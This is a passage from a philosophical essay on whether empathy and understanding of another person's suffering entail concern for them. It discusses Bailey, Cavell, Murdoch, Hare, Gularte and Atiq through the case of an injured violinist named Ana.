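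Even when the reply succeeds, it may not show that the empathizer has much concern. Simmons claims only that the empathizer wants to help to some degree, and he restricts the argument to concerns about basic goods such as life, freedom and bodily security. An investigator who winced at Ana's pain might sincerely want it to stop and still make her the low offer with the Friday deadline.

### People who have no concern for themselves

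The argument derives the onlooker's concern from the sufferer's concern for herself, so it does not account for concern toward a sufferer who has none. Simmons fairly answers that someone who thinks herself worthless usually still dislikes her misery, and others can share that dislike. He finds it harder to explain the concern people feel for a drug addict who does not care that her addiction is destroying her health, or for a small child whose parents have just died in a car accident and who does not understand that anything has happened.

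Simmons turns to Hoffman's looser definition of empathy, which requires only a feeling that fits the other person's situation. We would then share what the addict or the child would feel, or ought to feel, if they thought rationally and knew what was good for them. Julia Driver objects to a similar move by Slote in the symposium. She says that feeling sad for a man who doesn't yet know he has terminal cancer is different from catching an emotion from him. Slote replies that both involve one basic kind of emotional receptivity, which can respond to a person's situation as well as to her feelings.

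Hoffman's idea works well enough for the child, who would grieve if he understood. But the addict may already know the facts. Her hypothetical reaction includes concern only if we imagine her caring about her health as she should, and then we have supplied the concern ourselves. Simmons concedes that if empathy must be with a person's actual feelings, it is not always necessary for concern, though he thinks it typically is.

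Animals raise the same difficulty. Goldie thought that we can sympathize with a dog or a whale but not empathize with it. Simmons answers that a person can see that an animal in a factory farm is distressed and feel distress because of it, even if most of what it is like to be that animal remains a mystery. This is a good answer about pain, but it doesn't cover the wish that the animal should go on living, if the animal has no idea of its own future and so has no such wish for us to share.

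### What remains in dispute once the terms are fixed

Simmons and the defenders of the separation largely agree about recognition. He says that a person can understand another's suffering without feeling concern, so Ana's investigator is not a counterexample to his view. They can also agree that concern sometimes occurs without a shared feeling, if he gives up Hoffman's idea.

The two sides still disagree about affective empathy. Slote and Simmons think that sharing another person's distress about her own condition includes wishing for her relief. Defenders of the separation think that sharing it at most tends to cause this wish. The usual example of a sadist doesn't settle the disagreement, because he enjoys his victim's pain and so doesn't share her feeling. A better counterexample to Slote and Simmons would be someone who feels another person's fear as fear, knows that it is the other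 person's, isn't overwhelmed by it, and has no wish for it to end.

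## The view that recognising what an experience means to someone matters in itself

Some philosophers think that being understood can be good for a person whatever else it leads to. Someone in trouble often wants another person to see what the trouble means to her, and she may still want this after everyone has done all they can to help. Slote and Simmons, by contrast, value shared feeling largely for the concern it brings, and defenders of the separation treat understanding as something people can use well or badly.

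Adam Smith described this wish in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, writing that a sufferer longs for "that relief which nothing can afford him but the entire concord" of other people's feelings with his own. Smith rejected the explanation that we like others to share our feelings because they will then probably help us. He argued that the pleasure comes too quickly, and over matters too trivial, for anyone to have calculated the advantage. A man who tells a joke and sees that nobody else is laughing feels mortified at once, even though he needed no help.

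Smith also thought that fully sharing someone's feeling means approving of it. If so, the sufferer may really want agreement, and value fellow-feeling as a sign of it. Olivia Bailey, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, replies that we sometimes want others to empathize with a feeling we think is wrong, such as envy of a competitor's success.

### Bailey's humane understanding

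Bailey (2021), in *Empathy with vicious perspectives?*, describes someone who has just settled down with popcorn in front of the television when a friend phones. She had promised to help the friend move house and forgot. Now the couch looks wonderful to her and the request looks unreasonable. She counts the favours she has done this friend and skips the ones she has received. She knows her frustration is unfair, but it still makes sense to her because it fits how things look to her at that moment.

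Bailey calls an emotion intelligible to someone when that person sees it as fitting the value that things appear to have, whether or not she thinks they really have it. Bailey uses "empathy" to mean imagining another person's situation from that person's point of view and feeling a real emotion about it that matches hers. Suppose the woman tells a second friend about the phone call, and the friend empathises in this sense. The couch will look tempting to the friend too, and she will appreciate for herself why the frustration seems called for. Bailey calls this first-hand appreciation humane understanding.

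Humane understanding has limits. A general malaise may not involve seeing anything as good or bad, so there may be nothing for the malaise to fit. The empathizer must reflect on the emotion as well as feel it. Unemotional perspective-taking cannot give her humane understanding, because supposing that a spider is menacing is different from seeing it as menacing.

The second friend might say instead that she isn't surprised, because people often feel that way about keeping promises. Bailey thinks this would be disappointing, since the friend would find the frustration predictable without seeing the sense in it. In a more serious example, a woman discovers that a sloppy process at her plant may be putting many lives at risk. If she reports it, she may lose her salary and her colleagues' goodwill. She knows she should report it, but is in anguish because she badly wants to keep quiet. She turns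 to a confidante, who gently replies that when she imagines herself in that situation, only telling the truth appeals to her. Bailey expects the woman would feel lonelier than before.

Bailey infers from such cases that people need humane understanding. She says that if people suffer when they don't receive a certain kind of treatment, we have some reason to think the treatment contributes to their flourishing. She allows that it might be best for someone with a monstrous emotion if nobody entered into it. In *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*, Bailey (2022) adds that this understanding is valuable to the person who receives it, and not just as a means. She concludes that empathy is itself a way of caring, because it responds to a real need.

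The suffering is only moderate evidence of a need, since vain people suffer when nobody flatters them. The woman at the plant seems to want real understanding, though a critic could also say that she needs only to *feel* understood. If she learned that a sympathetic listener had been planning dinner while nodding along, she would probably think that she had been alone with her problem after all. She also needs to know that someone understands, because she will be just as lonely if a confidante understands perfectly but gives no sign of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes in its working definition of empathy a kind of listening that lets the other person appreciate that someone has empathized with her.

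Bailey's conclusion that empathy is a way of caring needs a qualification, because someone can meet a need without caring about the person who has it. A baker meets people's need for bread, perhaps only for the money, and a journalist may work hard to understand a widow's grief because he wants a good interview. Empathy seems to be a way of caring when someone offers it because the other person needs it. But then the caring lies in the reason for empathizing, and the journalist may understand the widow just as well as someone who empathizes for her sake.

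### What there is to recognise

Someone can recognise what an experience is like, why it is understandable, or what reason it gives other people to act. A man who has had panic attacks may know what George feels when he sees a mouse, yet see nothing in a mouse that seems to warrant panic. A nurse who cannot imagine the pain of a kidney stone still knows she has a strong reason to fetch morphine when her patient rates the pain at nine out of ten.

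Jefferson (2019), in *The Moral Significance of Empathy*, argues that knowing what suffering is like can teach us what reason we have to relieve it. On his account, a person who empathizes feels the same type of emotion or pain as the sufferer, at about the same intensity, and so gains phenomenal knowledge, or knowledge of what it is like to be in that state. The standard illustration of such knowledge is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but seems to learn something when she first sees colour. Jefferson argues that when we know what someone's suffering is like, we also learn how bad it is, in itself, for her, and so how strong one of our reasons to help her is.

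Critics say that we could find out what people feel by asking them, and so avoid the exhaustion and favouritism that come with sharing their feelings. Jefferson replies that we can learn what people feel by other methods, but only through empathy can we also learn what reasons their feelings give us. This seems too strong, because the nurse learned a good deal about her reasons from the number nine. A more modest claim would be that empathy lets us learn first-hand what we could otherwise learn second-hand from testimony.

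First-hand knowledge may be more precise, but only if the feelings match. Ana's desk partner feels a dread that fades on the bus home. If she measured Ana's dread by her own, she would underestimate both the dread and her reason to help. Jefferson's claim also concerns the badness of suffering. On a day when Ana is numb, there may be little suffering to share, but she could still lose the career she loves, and that also gives people a reason to help. Jefferson treats empathy as an input to moral deliberation, which must also take account of other reasons.

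### Whether recognition has to move anyone

Humane understanding does not include a wish to help. The empathizer's emotion is real, but she knows she is only imagining herself in the situation, so she doesn't act on the emotion in the usual way. Someone who empathizes with a bereaved mother doesn't wail, because she knows her own child is alive. Likewise, the second friend can see why the couch is so tempting without offering to carry any boxes.

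In *Moral Interiority*, Piper distinguishes imagining another's suffering from feeling it sympathetically, and thinks that the sympathetic feeling is what inclines us to help. In compassion, she says, the two are equally vivid. Someone loses his sense of himself as an agent if the suffering he imagines overwhelms his own response, and becomes absorbed in his own sympathy if the reverse happens. On Piper's distinction, someone could imagine suffering vividly without yet being inclined to relieve it.

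Recognising a reason may be different, because many philosophers hold that a rational person who judges that she has a reason to do something must have at least some motivation to do it. If they are right, and we learn through empathy how strong our reasons to help are, then a rational person who learned this would have a motive to help. But a nurse who learned it from a chart would also have one, so the motive would not depend on empathy. Other philosophers deny that such judgements must motivate a rational person, and say that an exhausted carer may see clearly that she has a reason to get up and have no motivation to do so. Atiq, in *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, makes the bolder proposal that too little concern for others' suffering can be explained by a lack of acquaintance with it.

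### Cavell on acknowledging pain

In his essay "Knowing and Acknowledging" (1969), the American philosopher Stanley Cavell responded to sceptics who say that we can never really know another person's pain because we cannot have it ourselves. He suggested that we often fail sufferers by not acknowledging their pain, rather than by not knowing about it. A man can know that he is late and still refuse to acknowledge it. To acknowledge it, he has to do or reveal something, for example by apologising. Another person's suffering similarly makes a claim on us, and we acknowledge the suffering by responding to that claim.

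Cavell contrasted a failure to know, which may be only a lack of knowledge, with a failure to acknowledge, which is the presence of something, such as callousness or exhaustion. He treated acknowledgment as a standard for judging any response to a person, including silence, and did not mean that people always respond with sympathy or always should. By this standard, a surgeon who reads out Ana's test results and then reaches for the next file has still responded to her, but has done it badly.

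Bailey is concerned with a friend who cannot see why a feeling makes sense, while Cavell is concerned with someone who may know everything he needs to know and still not respond. The two accounts are largely compatible, because understanding can relieve loneliness only if the lonely person becomes aware of it. But they seem to differ about a visitor who sits with Ana and honestly says, "I can't imagine what this is like for you." The visitor has not given Ana humane understanding, but she may have acknowledged Ana's pain, and many people in Ana's position would be grateful for that. If so, humane understanding is not the only thing that relieves this kind of loneliness.

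### Murdoch on looking again

The philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch borrowed the word "attention" from Simone Weil and used it to mean a just and loving gaze directed at an individual. In "The Idea of Perfection", from *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she imagined a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him. The woman finds her daughter-in-law good-hearted but unpolished, noisy and tiresomely juvenile, though she behaves very correctly and never lets it show. In time she tells herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. She gradually comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and delightfully youthful.

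Murdoch supposed that the daughter-in-law might by then have emigrated or died, so the mother-in-law's change of view could not affect how she treats the girl. The girl therefore gets no relief from loneliness, and may never know that anything has changed. Murdoch still thought that the mother-in-law had been morally active and had done something worth doing. The mother-in-law has to stop letting her own jealousy affect what she sees, but she need not recreate any of the girl's feelings.

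The mother-in-law may be unable to tell whether her new view is truer or only kinder. Murdoch admitted that some people would say the woman was deluding herself, and chose to consider a case in which she isn't. This is a fair way to show that inner changes can matter morally. But Murdoch makes love part of attention from the start, so her example cannot show that someone who started without love would acquire it by seeing accurately.

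### Whether good people can understand bad feelings

If people need others to enter into their feelings, good people may be poor at doing this for someone whose feelings are ugly. The philosopher Adam Morton raised an early version of this worry in *Empathy for the devil* (2011), which distinguishes knowing why someone did something from knowing how she was able to do it. A frightened woman on a high diving board has reasons both to dive and to climb back down. If she dives, her beliefs and desires explain why, but an onlooker needs some sense of the fear she had to overcome to understand how she managed it.

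Morton thinks that the decency that keeps people from doing atrocious things also keeps them from imagining how anyone could do them. He describes a religious prison visitor who is trying to understand a man jailed for a violent assault. The visitor remembers making a racist remark to a taxi driver when he was late for a flight, and feels that he now understands. Morton suspects that he doesn't, because the remark was a single lapse that the visitor regretted, whereas the prisoner habitually flies into rages and has accepted this about himself. Morton calls a warm feeling of this kind pseudo-empathy when it comes without understanding.

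An innocent act might be a better comparison. Morton imagines a dog owner who can't bear to pick up after her dog until she learns to think of the mess as fallen chocolate cake. The trick works every day, and a violent man could have an equally reliable way of overcoming his inhibitions. But people don't like to find that ordinary acts resemble atrocities, so according to Morton they underestimate how well they could understand people who do terrible things and overestimate how well they understand their friends.

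Bailey agrees that virtue may restrict empathy, but she doesn't think that the main problem is failing to predict what people will do. A good person can learn from observation how selfish people behave. What worries her is that a good person may be unable to give others the humane understanding they need. Her puzzle comes from four claims that are each plausible and cannot all be true:

1. A fully virtuous person never finds a wrong action attractive, even in imagination.
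2. To empathize with someone who finds a wrong action attractive, one has to find it attractive in imagination.
3. People who find wrong actions attractive sometimes need others to empathize with them.
4. A fully virtuous person is able to give others what they need.

The claim about virtue comes from John McDowell, who holds that when a virtuous person sees what she must do, any reasons for acting otherwise are silenced. Suppose a seller has left a pile of expensive pears unguarded. Someone of middling virtue notices that she could pocket one and resists, while a virtuous person never sees taking one as an option. McDowell's view ranks the virtuous person higher, even though both leave the pears alone. Bailey asks why, if finding theft attractive counts against someone even when she doesn't act on it, it should stop counting when the situation is imaginary.

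The first of two solutions Bailey considers is that virtuous people have a "home" sensibility that guides their own lives, but can slip into others to empathize, much as someone might go back to the French of her childhood. Bailey's blog post *Empathy, sensibility, and the novelist's imagination* compares this to moving in and out of moods, and suggests that an optimist might draw on her own melancholy to empathize with a gloomy friend. Goldie's doubts about imagining other people's dispositions are an obstacle to this solution. To a timid person a puppy simply looks scary, and someone who has to keep that timidity in mind while imagining the puppy is not seeing it as the timid person does. Bailey adds that the solution seems to permit too much, since a virtuous person could then delight in the thought of murdering a child as long as her aim was to empathize.

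Her other solution is a division of labour, in which people with ordinary faults provide the understanding that saints cannot. This has some appeal, but it means giving up the idea that a perfectly virtuous person would always respond best to someone's need.

Sofroni (2025), in *Empathy and virtue*, rejects the picture of virtue that creates the puzzle. He cites Jesus in the garden of Gethsemane, who asks God to spare him the suffering ahead but adds that God's will should be done, not his own. Readers do not usually take this as a lapse in virtue. Sofroni concludes that a virtuous person can grieve over what she will lose by doing right, and for a time even feel more drawn to the alternative, as long as she remains steadfast. She may be emotionally torn but not practically torn, because she never considers acting otherwise. She could therefore empathize with the woman at the plant, who dreads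 losing her comfortable life. Sofroni says the woman's wavering is not an emotional state, so no one could empathize with it.

His reply works well when the tempting option offers something worth wanting, such as a secure income. It works less well for someone who enjoys a rival's failure, because virtuous people would not ordinarily regret missing that pleasure. Bailey had already made this point about the proposal that virtuous people can be torn between real goods. Sofroni may also dismiss wavering too quickly. The woman at the plant may be ashamed of wavering and frightened of what she will decide, and she could well want someone to understand those feelings.

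The puzzle matters even to people who doubt that anyone is perfectly virtuous, since most people cannot imagine feeling certain temptations. It also gives some support to distinguishing concern from understanding. Bailey stresses that the limits she describes apply only to emotional perspective-taking, so a virtuous person can still know what others feel and be deeply concerned for them. If Bailey is right about those limits, the person who cares most about someone may be unable to understand some of their feelings in the way they want.

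### What Ana's friend and the investigator give her

Ana needs her friend's help and concern. But when the friend says that Ana could always teach, she shows that she doesn't see why teaching looks to Ana like a loss. The friend could think the second operation a mistake and still understand why even a small chance of playing seems to Ana worth the risk. Until she understands this, Ana has to face that part of the accident without her. The friend could begin, as the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example did, by suspecting that her first view was too simple.

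The older violinist who lost her own career could probably give Ana this understanding quickly. Suppose Ana admits that she hopes her replacement plays badly. A kind friend might be shocked, or assure her that she doesn't mean it. The older woman laughs because she remembers wishing the same thing. She hasn't approved of the wish or helped Ana's hand, but Ana is less alone with what she feels.

Whether the investigator has humane understanding depends on how he came to know so much. If he worked out coolly that Ana would pay to avoid the hearing, he has only predicted what she would do. He understands her in Bailey's sense if he imagined the hearing from her side and felt some of her horror at having to call herself finished, even if he keeps this to himself. If he sincerely told her that he could see why she still says "I play", she might feel relieved, and she would be right to think that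 he understood. She will probably wish he had understood her less when she finds out how he arrived at his offer. On Cavell's view, he would have failed to acknowledge her pain despite understanding it, because he responded to it as an opportunity.

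## The view that fully understanding suffering makes indifference impossible

Ana's investigator may have felt some of her horror at the hearing and still made his offer. A few philosophers would say that he can't have understood it fully, because nobody who fully understood another person's suffering could be indifferent to it, let alone enjoy it. The hardest case for their view is an imagined version of the Roman emperor Caligula who knows exactly how his victims' pain feels and enjoys it more because he knows. If such a man is possible, then someone can understand another person's suffering perfectly without being concerned for that person.

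Philosophers have offered at least four arguments that an investigator who understands suffering but is indifferent to it cannot exist, or that he is missing something. To show that understanding brings *concern*, an argument must establish that whoever understands the suffering wants things to go better for the person who is actually suffering. It must also use a standard of understanding that people can meet, or we would learn little from it about the investigator or anyone else.

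### Nagel on other people as equally real

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) starts with prudence. Someone who will need Italian next year has a reason to start lessons now, and if he saw no such reason, he would treat next year as less real than today. Nagel thought indifference to other people rests on a similar mistake.

Suppose a passenger on a crowded bus is standing on a stranger's foot, and the stranger asks how he would like it. The passenger has to admit that he would resent it as well as dislike it, and would think that the person hurting him had a reason to move. If so, the reason can't depend on whose foot it is. If he denies that the stranger's pain gives him a reason to move, he is treating himself as the only fully real person on the bus.

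This argument directly concerns the actual sufferer, because it gives a reason to stop hurting that particular stranger. It also requires little understanding, since the passenger only has to grasp that the stranger is as real as he is. But Caligula seems to understand this much too. He has no doubt that his victims are real, and torturing dummies would bore him. He may hold that everyone has a reason to relieve their own pain but not anyone else's. He applies this principle to himself as well, so if he is consistent he won't resent an assassin. He can hold this harsh view without thinking that he is the only real person.

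Nagel later accepted that some reasons apply only to the people whose projects and commitments create them. He still thought that pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it. But this is a claim about reasons, and a person could recognise that other people are real without accepting it.

### Hare on wanting what others want

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare tried to connect understanding with people's preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he thought anyone who sincerely says a person ought to do something must have an overriding desire for that person to do it. He also held that a moral judgement about one situation applies to every situation just like it, including those where the people have swapped places. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he used these ideas to argue for a form of utilitarianism. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism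 by Way of Preference Change?*, works through the argument with an example.

Two students, John and Mary, are waiting for their teacher at the department. Because the weather is beautiful, he would rather cycle in than drive, with a strength of +4. The students dislike waiting and would prefer him not to cycle, with strengths of −3 and −2. A utilitarian who wants to satisfy people's preferences adds these numbers, gets −1, and tells the teacher to drive. Rabinowicz admits that measuring different people's preferences on one scale is highly contentious, but Hare more or less assumed it could be done.

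Hare wanted to show that the teacher would reach the same answer by understanding his students and thinking morally. The teacher imagines being John, with John's character, beliefs and desires, and realises that he would then want the teacher not to cycle. Hare's next step uses a principle that Allan Gibbard named conditional reflection: if I fully know what I would prefer in an imagined situation, I must now have a preference about that situation with the same direction and strength. Hare thought Gibbard had read him correctly, as Daskal notes in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking* (2019).

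The principle is plausible in everyday cases. A patient who isn't thirsty now, but knows she would wake from an operation desperate for water, wants someone to leave a glass by her bed if she has the operation. Hare thought the principle followed from the meaning of "I", because a person who calls someone "I" partly expresses concern that this someone should get what he wants. If Hare is right, the teacher ends up with three preferences about cycling.

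| Situation | Whose position the teacher has in it | His present preference about cycling |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | his own | +4 |
| Imagined | John's | −3 |
| Imagined | Mary's | −2 |

The disagreement among three people is now a conflict within the teacher, who can settle it by weighing the wants against each other, as he would with two of his own. The result is −1 again, so he drives.

But these preferences don't conflict, as Schueler and Persson pointed out in the 1980s. The teacher wants to cycle as things are. He also wants the teacher not to cycle in an imagined situation where he himself is John. If he cycles to work today, he satisfies the first preference without frustrating the second, because the imagined situation never happens. Similarly, someone who would want an umbrella in the rain can leave hers at home on a dry day. Rabinowicz calls this the No-Conflict Problem.

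Hare could answer that the teacher hasn't finished, because a moral judgement must be the same for all three situations. So the teacher might extend his own preference to each imagined situation and check whether it outweighs the student's preference there. If John were the only student, this would give the utilitarian answer, since +4 outweighs −3. With two students it doesn't, because the teacher weighs his +4 against John's −3 in one imagined situation and Mary's −2 in the other, but never against both together. He cycles, although the total is still −1.

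Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed that the teacher should look for a single preference about all three situations that departs as little as possible from those he has. Measuring the departure as straight-line distance in space gives the average, −1/3, and adding up the three differences gives the middle value, −2, so he drives either way. If his wish to cycle had been +10, the two measures would have disagreed, because the average would have favoured cycling while the middle value would still have been −2. Straight-line distance gives extra weight to large departures, which seems to be a concession to fairness, and Rabinowicz can't explain why this measure should be the one that agrees with utilitarianism. He also considers Daniel Elstein's suggestion that the teacher turn each preference into a provisional "ought" covering all three situations and only then weigh them. This gives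 −1, but Rabinowicz doesn't know what justifies forming the provisional "oughts".

A critic of Hare can make the same objection to each of these repairs. In each, the teacher gives weight to his real students because he is trying to make a moral judgement, and understanding the students doesn't by itself make him try. Hare admitted that a person could avoid his argument by making no moral judgements. Caligula could know exactly how the arena looks to a prisoner, want the guards to hold back the lions in the imagined situation in which he is that prisoner, and still order them to open the gate.

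Zeno Vendler tried to close the gap. He argued that when the teacher imagines being John, he pictures the actual room where John is now sitting, from John's point of view, rather than a different situation. The teacher's new preference is then about what happens today, and it does conflict with his wish to cycle. Rabinowicz finds this attractive but thinks it removes the support for conditional reflection. The patient wants the glass of water because she cares what happens to *her*. If the teacher imagines John's actual wait, nothing in it happens to the teacher, so his concern for himself gives him no reason to share John's wish, and he would have to care about John already to share it.

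Conditional reflection also seems false for preferences that one thinks corrupt. Rabinowicz points out that he would want to cause pain if he were a sadist, but knowing this doesn't make him now want his sadistic self to succeed. Daskal defends a restricted argument, in which an onlooker takes on only the preferences he considers evaluatively informed. If a man has learned to think little of himself, the onlooker may give the man's interests more weight than the man does. Daskal accepts that this argument doesn't establish utilitarianism on its own. The restriction is sensible, but it leaves much to the onlooker's values. A ruler who despises weakness could dismiss a prisoner's wish for mercy as cowardly and so not take it on.

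Hare's standard of understanding is demanding because fully knowing a preference includes knowing how strong it is. People probably come close enough in simple cases, such as a teacher's understanding of someone who is waiting, because every teacher has waited for somebody. Ana's friend would find it much harder to know how strongly Ana wants the second operation.

### Gularte's case against the ideal sadist

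Gularte (2023), in *Suffering is bad*, starts from how suffering feels, and doesn't assume that the person who understands it is trying to be moral. The argument has two premises:

1. To understand fully that another person is suffering, one has to represent her suffering experientially, by having or vividly recreating a feeling like hers at that moment.
2. Anyone who takes an attitude to an experience that she represents in this way as suffering can only be intrinsically against it.

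If both are true, no Caligula can fully understand his victims' suffering and enjoy it for its own sake, and no one can fully understand it and judge that it doesn't matter. Gularte hopes to persuade moral sceptics. Many of them deny that anything is objectively bad largely because an all-knowing sadist seems possible. If everyone who fully understood a fact would be against it, many sceptics would have to agree that the fact was bad.

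Gularte defends the second premise by considering one's own suffering. Suffering differs from physical pain, since people who enjoy the burn of a chilli are in pain but don't suffer. An experience of suffering is emotionally unpleasant on the whole, to some definite degree. Suppose a widow comes to value her grief just for the way it feels. Valuing something involves feeling positive about it at least sometimes, and here she must feel positive about her grief when she has it fully in view, and therefore feels it. But that positive feeling becomes part of her experience and makes it less unpleasant, so the grief she values is milder than the one she started with. Her grief also becomes milder if she becomes neutral about it.

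Opposing her grief doesn't change it in this way, because suffering already includes an aversion to itself. She can also still value the original grief for what it shows or leads to, such as her love or her recovery.

In one test case, a man is enjoying a lollipop when an insult about his hair hurts him, and his unpleasant feelings outweigh his pleasant ones by three to one. When the lollipop is gone, he takes exactly as much pleasure in his own suffering as he had taken in the lollipop. The ratio is still three to one, and he now values suffering that is as bad as before. Gularte accepts this, but says that the man is now having a different experience, because it no longer includes the lollipop. So people can, in a sense, value their own suffering, but they can't come to value a particular experience of suffering without changing it.

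Gularte needs the first premise to extend the argument to other people, because their suffering doesn't become milder when somebody else enjoys it. Suppose that Mary, the colour scientist, has seen a blue sky and goes back to her colourless room. She seems to know less about blue once she has forgotten how it looked, and to regain that knowledge when she vividly remembers the sky. On this view, people understand an experience best while they are having it or reliving it.

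Someone can relive an experience without properly connecting it to another person. Job bites into a soft, mealy apple, and two of his friends think about it. Eliphaz vividly remembers the texture and adds, in words, that Job is having an experience of that type. Bildad uses his vivid memory to represent Job's own experience, much as readers of a gripping biography vividly imagine the events it describes. Gularte holds that Bildad gets closer to full understanding, because Eliphaz could have his thought while only dimly appreciating that other people have experiences at all. People also think in Bildad's way about their own pasts. When a woman remembers a burrito she ate last week, the taste she imagines today represents the one she had then.

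Gularte argues that Caligula cannot fully understand Job's misery by recreating it in imagination while also delighting in it, much as people enjoy a frightening film, because both feelings would belong to one state of one mind. If Caligula is delighted, his state as a whole is less unpleasant than Job's, so the suffering he represents is milder than Job's. If he has sealed off the recreated misery so that his delight doesn't affect it, then a part of his mind understands Job, but Caligula himself does not.

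This reply depends on the idea that Caligula's *whole* state must be as unpleasant as Job's, and it isn't clear why it must. Part of Caligula's experience might represent the whole of Job's, just as a photograph of a dark room can hang in a bright one. The requirement also seems to exclude some kind people from fully understanding Job. If a nurse recreates his misery while she enjoys a warm fire, her experience is milder than his too, so she doesn't fully understand him either. Gularte could answer that the nurse might let the fire go out and still be against Job's suffering, whereas Caligula can't give up his delight and still delight in that suffering. That answers the objection about the nurse, but it doesn't explain why only a whole experience can represent a whole experience.

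Even if the reply succeeds, Caligula might feel Job's misery fully for a second, recoil, and then spend the evening savouring the thought of it. Gularte would say that by evening Caligula no longer quite knows what he is savouring, like someone who praises a film he dimly remembers. Even if so, Job is hardly better off. The argument also concerns only what people value for its own sake. A tyrant who tortures people in order to feel powerful could fully understand their suffering, be intrinsically against it, and still think that feeling powerful outweighs it. And the second premise covers only people who take some attitude to the suffering, so it doesn't apply to an official who signs the order without forming one.

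A person can also oppose Job's suffering without being concerned for Job. On Gularte's account, Caligula only has to grasp that someone other than himself is suffering, no matter who. He could want the suffering to stop, but not for Job's sake, just as someone who hates waste can want a tap turned off. Someone concerned for Job would also mind losses that Job never feels.

People can meet this standard of understanding only for short periods. Gularte thinks it very unlikely that anyone can knowingly recreate the exact degree of another person's suffering, but argues that this doesn't matter, because valuing whatever degree one did recreate would reduce it. So people may come near enough at times, for instance while a friend describes what happened to her. But by this standard the older violinist, who can recall her own loss calmly and find the right words for Ana's, would understand Ana less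 than fully whenever she felt calm, though most people would probably say she understood Ana fully. Gularte says the demand for a present feeling is probably the claim that most needs support, and makes the conclusion conditional on it.

### Direct awareness of another person's pain

Colin Marshall's *Compassionate Moral Realism* (2018) defends a related view. It uses the example of someone with perfectly reliable blindsight, who always knows where the furniture is but has no visual experience of the room. She seems to lack something that sighted people have, which Marshall calls being in touch with the things around her. He thinks a person who knows that someone else is in pain but feels none himself is in a similar position. Compassionate people are in touch with the other person's pain, because what they feel resembles it.

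Atiq and Duncan, in *I Feel Your Pain*, agree that the woman with blindsight lacks something valuable, but doubt that compassion supplies anything of the same kind. Unlike a person who sees a chair and is directly aware of it, a person who winces at someone's pain is directly aware only of her own discomfort. If being in touch just means knowing what pain is like, she may already know that from pains she had years ago. Atiq (2025), in *Knowledge by acquaintance & impartial virtue*, adds that Marshall hasn't adequately explained what is wrong with someone who feels a pang of compassion and then looks away.

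Atiq bases his own argument on acquaintance, Bertrand Russell's term for direct awareness of a thing, as opposed to knowledge of truths about it. When Ana has a headache, she is acquainted with it. Her doctor may know its cause and how long it will last without being acquainted with it. Atiq counts acquaintance as a kind of knowledge, and thinks suffering involves acquaintance with both a particular pain and a particular felt aversion to that pain.

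Suppose, then, that somebody could be acquainted with Ana's own pain and her own aversion to it. Atiq argues that he would necessarily be averse to her pain, because he would be feeling an aversion that has her pain as its object. One might object that he would feel it as *Ana's* aversion and remain unmoved. Atiq answers that nothing in how an aversion feels marks it as one person's rather than another's. He cites Hume, who looked into himself for a self and found only particular perceptions, such as heat, love or pain. He also imagines two people who share a brain and a single headache. Each might feel the headache as her own, without knowing that anyone else had it.

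A real case comes fairly close to this. Krista and Tatiana are conjoined twins with a band of tissue connecting their brains, and each seems to have some access to the other's experiences. After a fall while sledging, Krista reported that she felt her sister's pain but that it didn't hurt her, which sounds like awareness of a pain without aversion to it. But their mother said that both girls eventually cried, and Krista agreed that she was crying because her sister had hurt herself. Atiq isn't sure how to interpret the case, but suggests that Krista may have felt a milder pain, or that the connection may not have carried all of the feeling.

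If Atiq is right, anyone acquainted with Ana's suffering would feel a wish to end it as strong as her own, though they might not act on it, since other desires might be stronger. The wish would be about Ana's actual pain. But he concedes that probably nobody has ever been acquainted with another person's suffering, and that such acquaintance may be impossible. Atiq and Duncan distinguish having the very same pain as someone from having a pain of the same type, and allow that either can be complete or partial. They think ordinary people can manage only a partial match in type, as when two people get sunburnt on the same beach. To match the actor Elijah Wood's sunburn completely, a person would also need his body, memories and personality.

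Atiq thinks that lacking this knowledge can explain indifference even though no one can attain it, just as a mathematician may fail to win the Fields Medal because what he was trying to prove can't be proved. He accepts that the lack can't explain the difference between Caligula and the most devoted nurse, since she lacks acquaintance with her patients' suffering just as he does with his victims'. He suggests that morality may require more than anyone manages, and that the same ignorance may explain ordinary failings as well as extreme ones.

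Atiq uses empathy to explain why the nurse is nonetheless better placed. A person who is distressed by someone's pain is in a state rather like acquaintance with it, and she can seem to herself to be directly aware of the pain. If she really were, she could make the awareness easier to bear by relieving the pain. She could also ask a neuroscientist to switch the awareness off, but then she would give up knowledge for comfort, which Atiq regards as a failure of intellectual courage. He says the same about taking a pill to suppress empathy, which he compares to refusing to believe an unwelcome truth.

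This is a reasonable criticism of the colleague who uses the other corridor, but it applies less well to someone who neither looks away nor helps. A novelist could sit with Ana for an afternoon, feel wretched on her behalf, and go home and write it all down. The novelist has put knowledge before comfort. Atiq thinks helping is the only psychologically workable way for an empathic person to do this, but some people can bear a good deal of distress. Caligula enjoys watching suffering, so he hardly needs courage to look at it.

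People who help for Atiq's reasons may also seem selfish, since they want to end a pain that they themselves feel. He replies that a person in pain usually just wants *this pain* to stop, and need not be thinking of it as hers. That works for two people who share a headache, because the pain one wants to stop is also the other's. In ordinary empathy, though, "this pain" is the empathiser's own distress, which might stop if she went for a walk. So her wish is certain to be about Ana's pain only if she shares that very pain, which may be impossible. Even then, Atiq and Duncan note, she might want the pain to stop because she was feeling it herself, and her motive might then deserve no moral praise.

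Atiq and Duncan also offer a more modest account, which doesn't require empathy to seem like direct awareness of another's pain. They point out that people soon forget much of the detail of an experience once it ends, so tasting an exotic fruit again can feel like being reminded of something forgotten. People can share another's pain, at least partly, and while they do, they therefore know more about it than they could from memory. Atiq and Duncan expect a rational person who wants to preserve such knowledge to act in ways that benefit others, for example by relieving the pain.

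It's hard to see why wanting to preserve the knowledge would lead anyone to relieve the pain. If Ana recovers, there will be no pain to share, and the detailed knowledge of it will fade. Atiq would presumably say that someone who helps Ana changes the facts and can still know them, while someone who looks away chooses ignorance. That is fair, but it shows only that someone who loves knowledge is free to help, as the novelist was. Atiq also remarks that wanting to know another person's experience for its own sake is often already a way of caring about her, in which case the concern came before the understanding.

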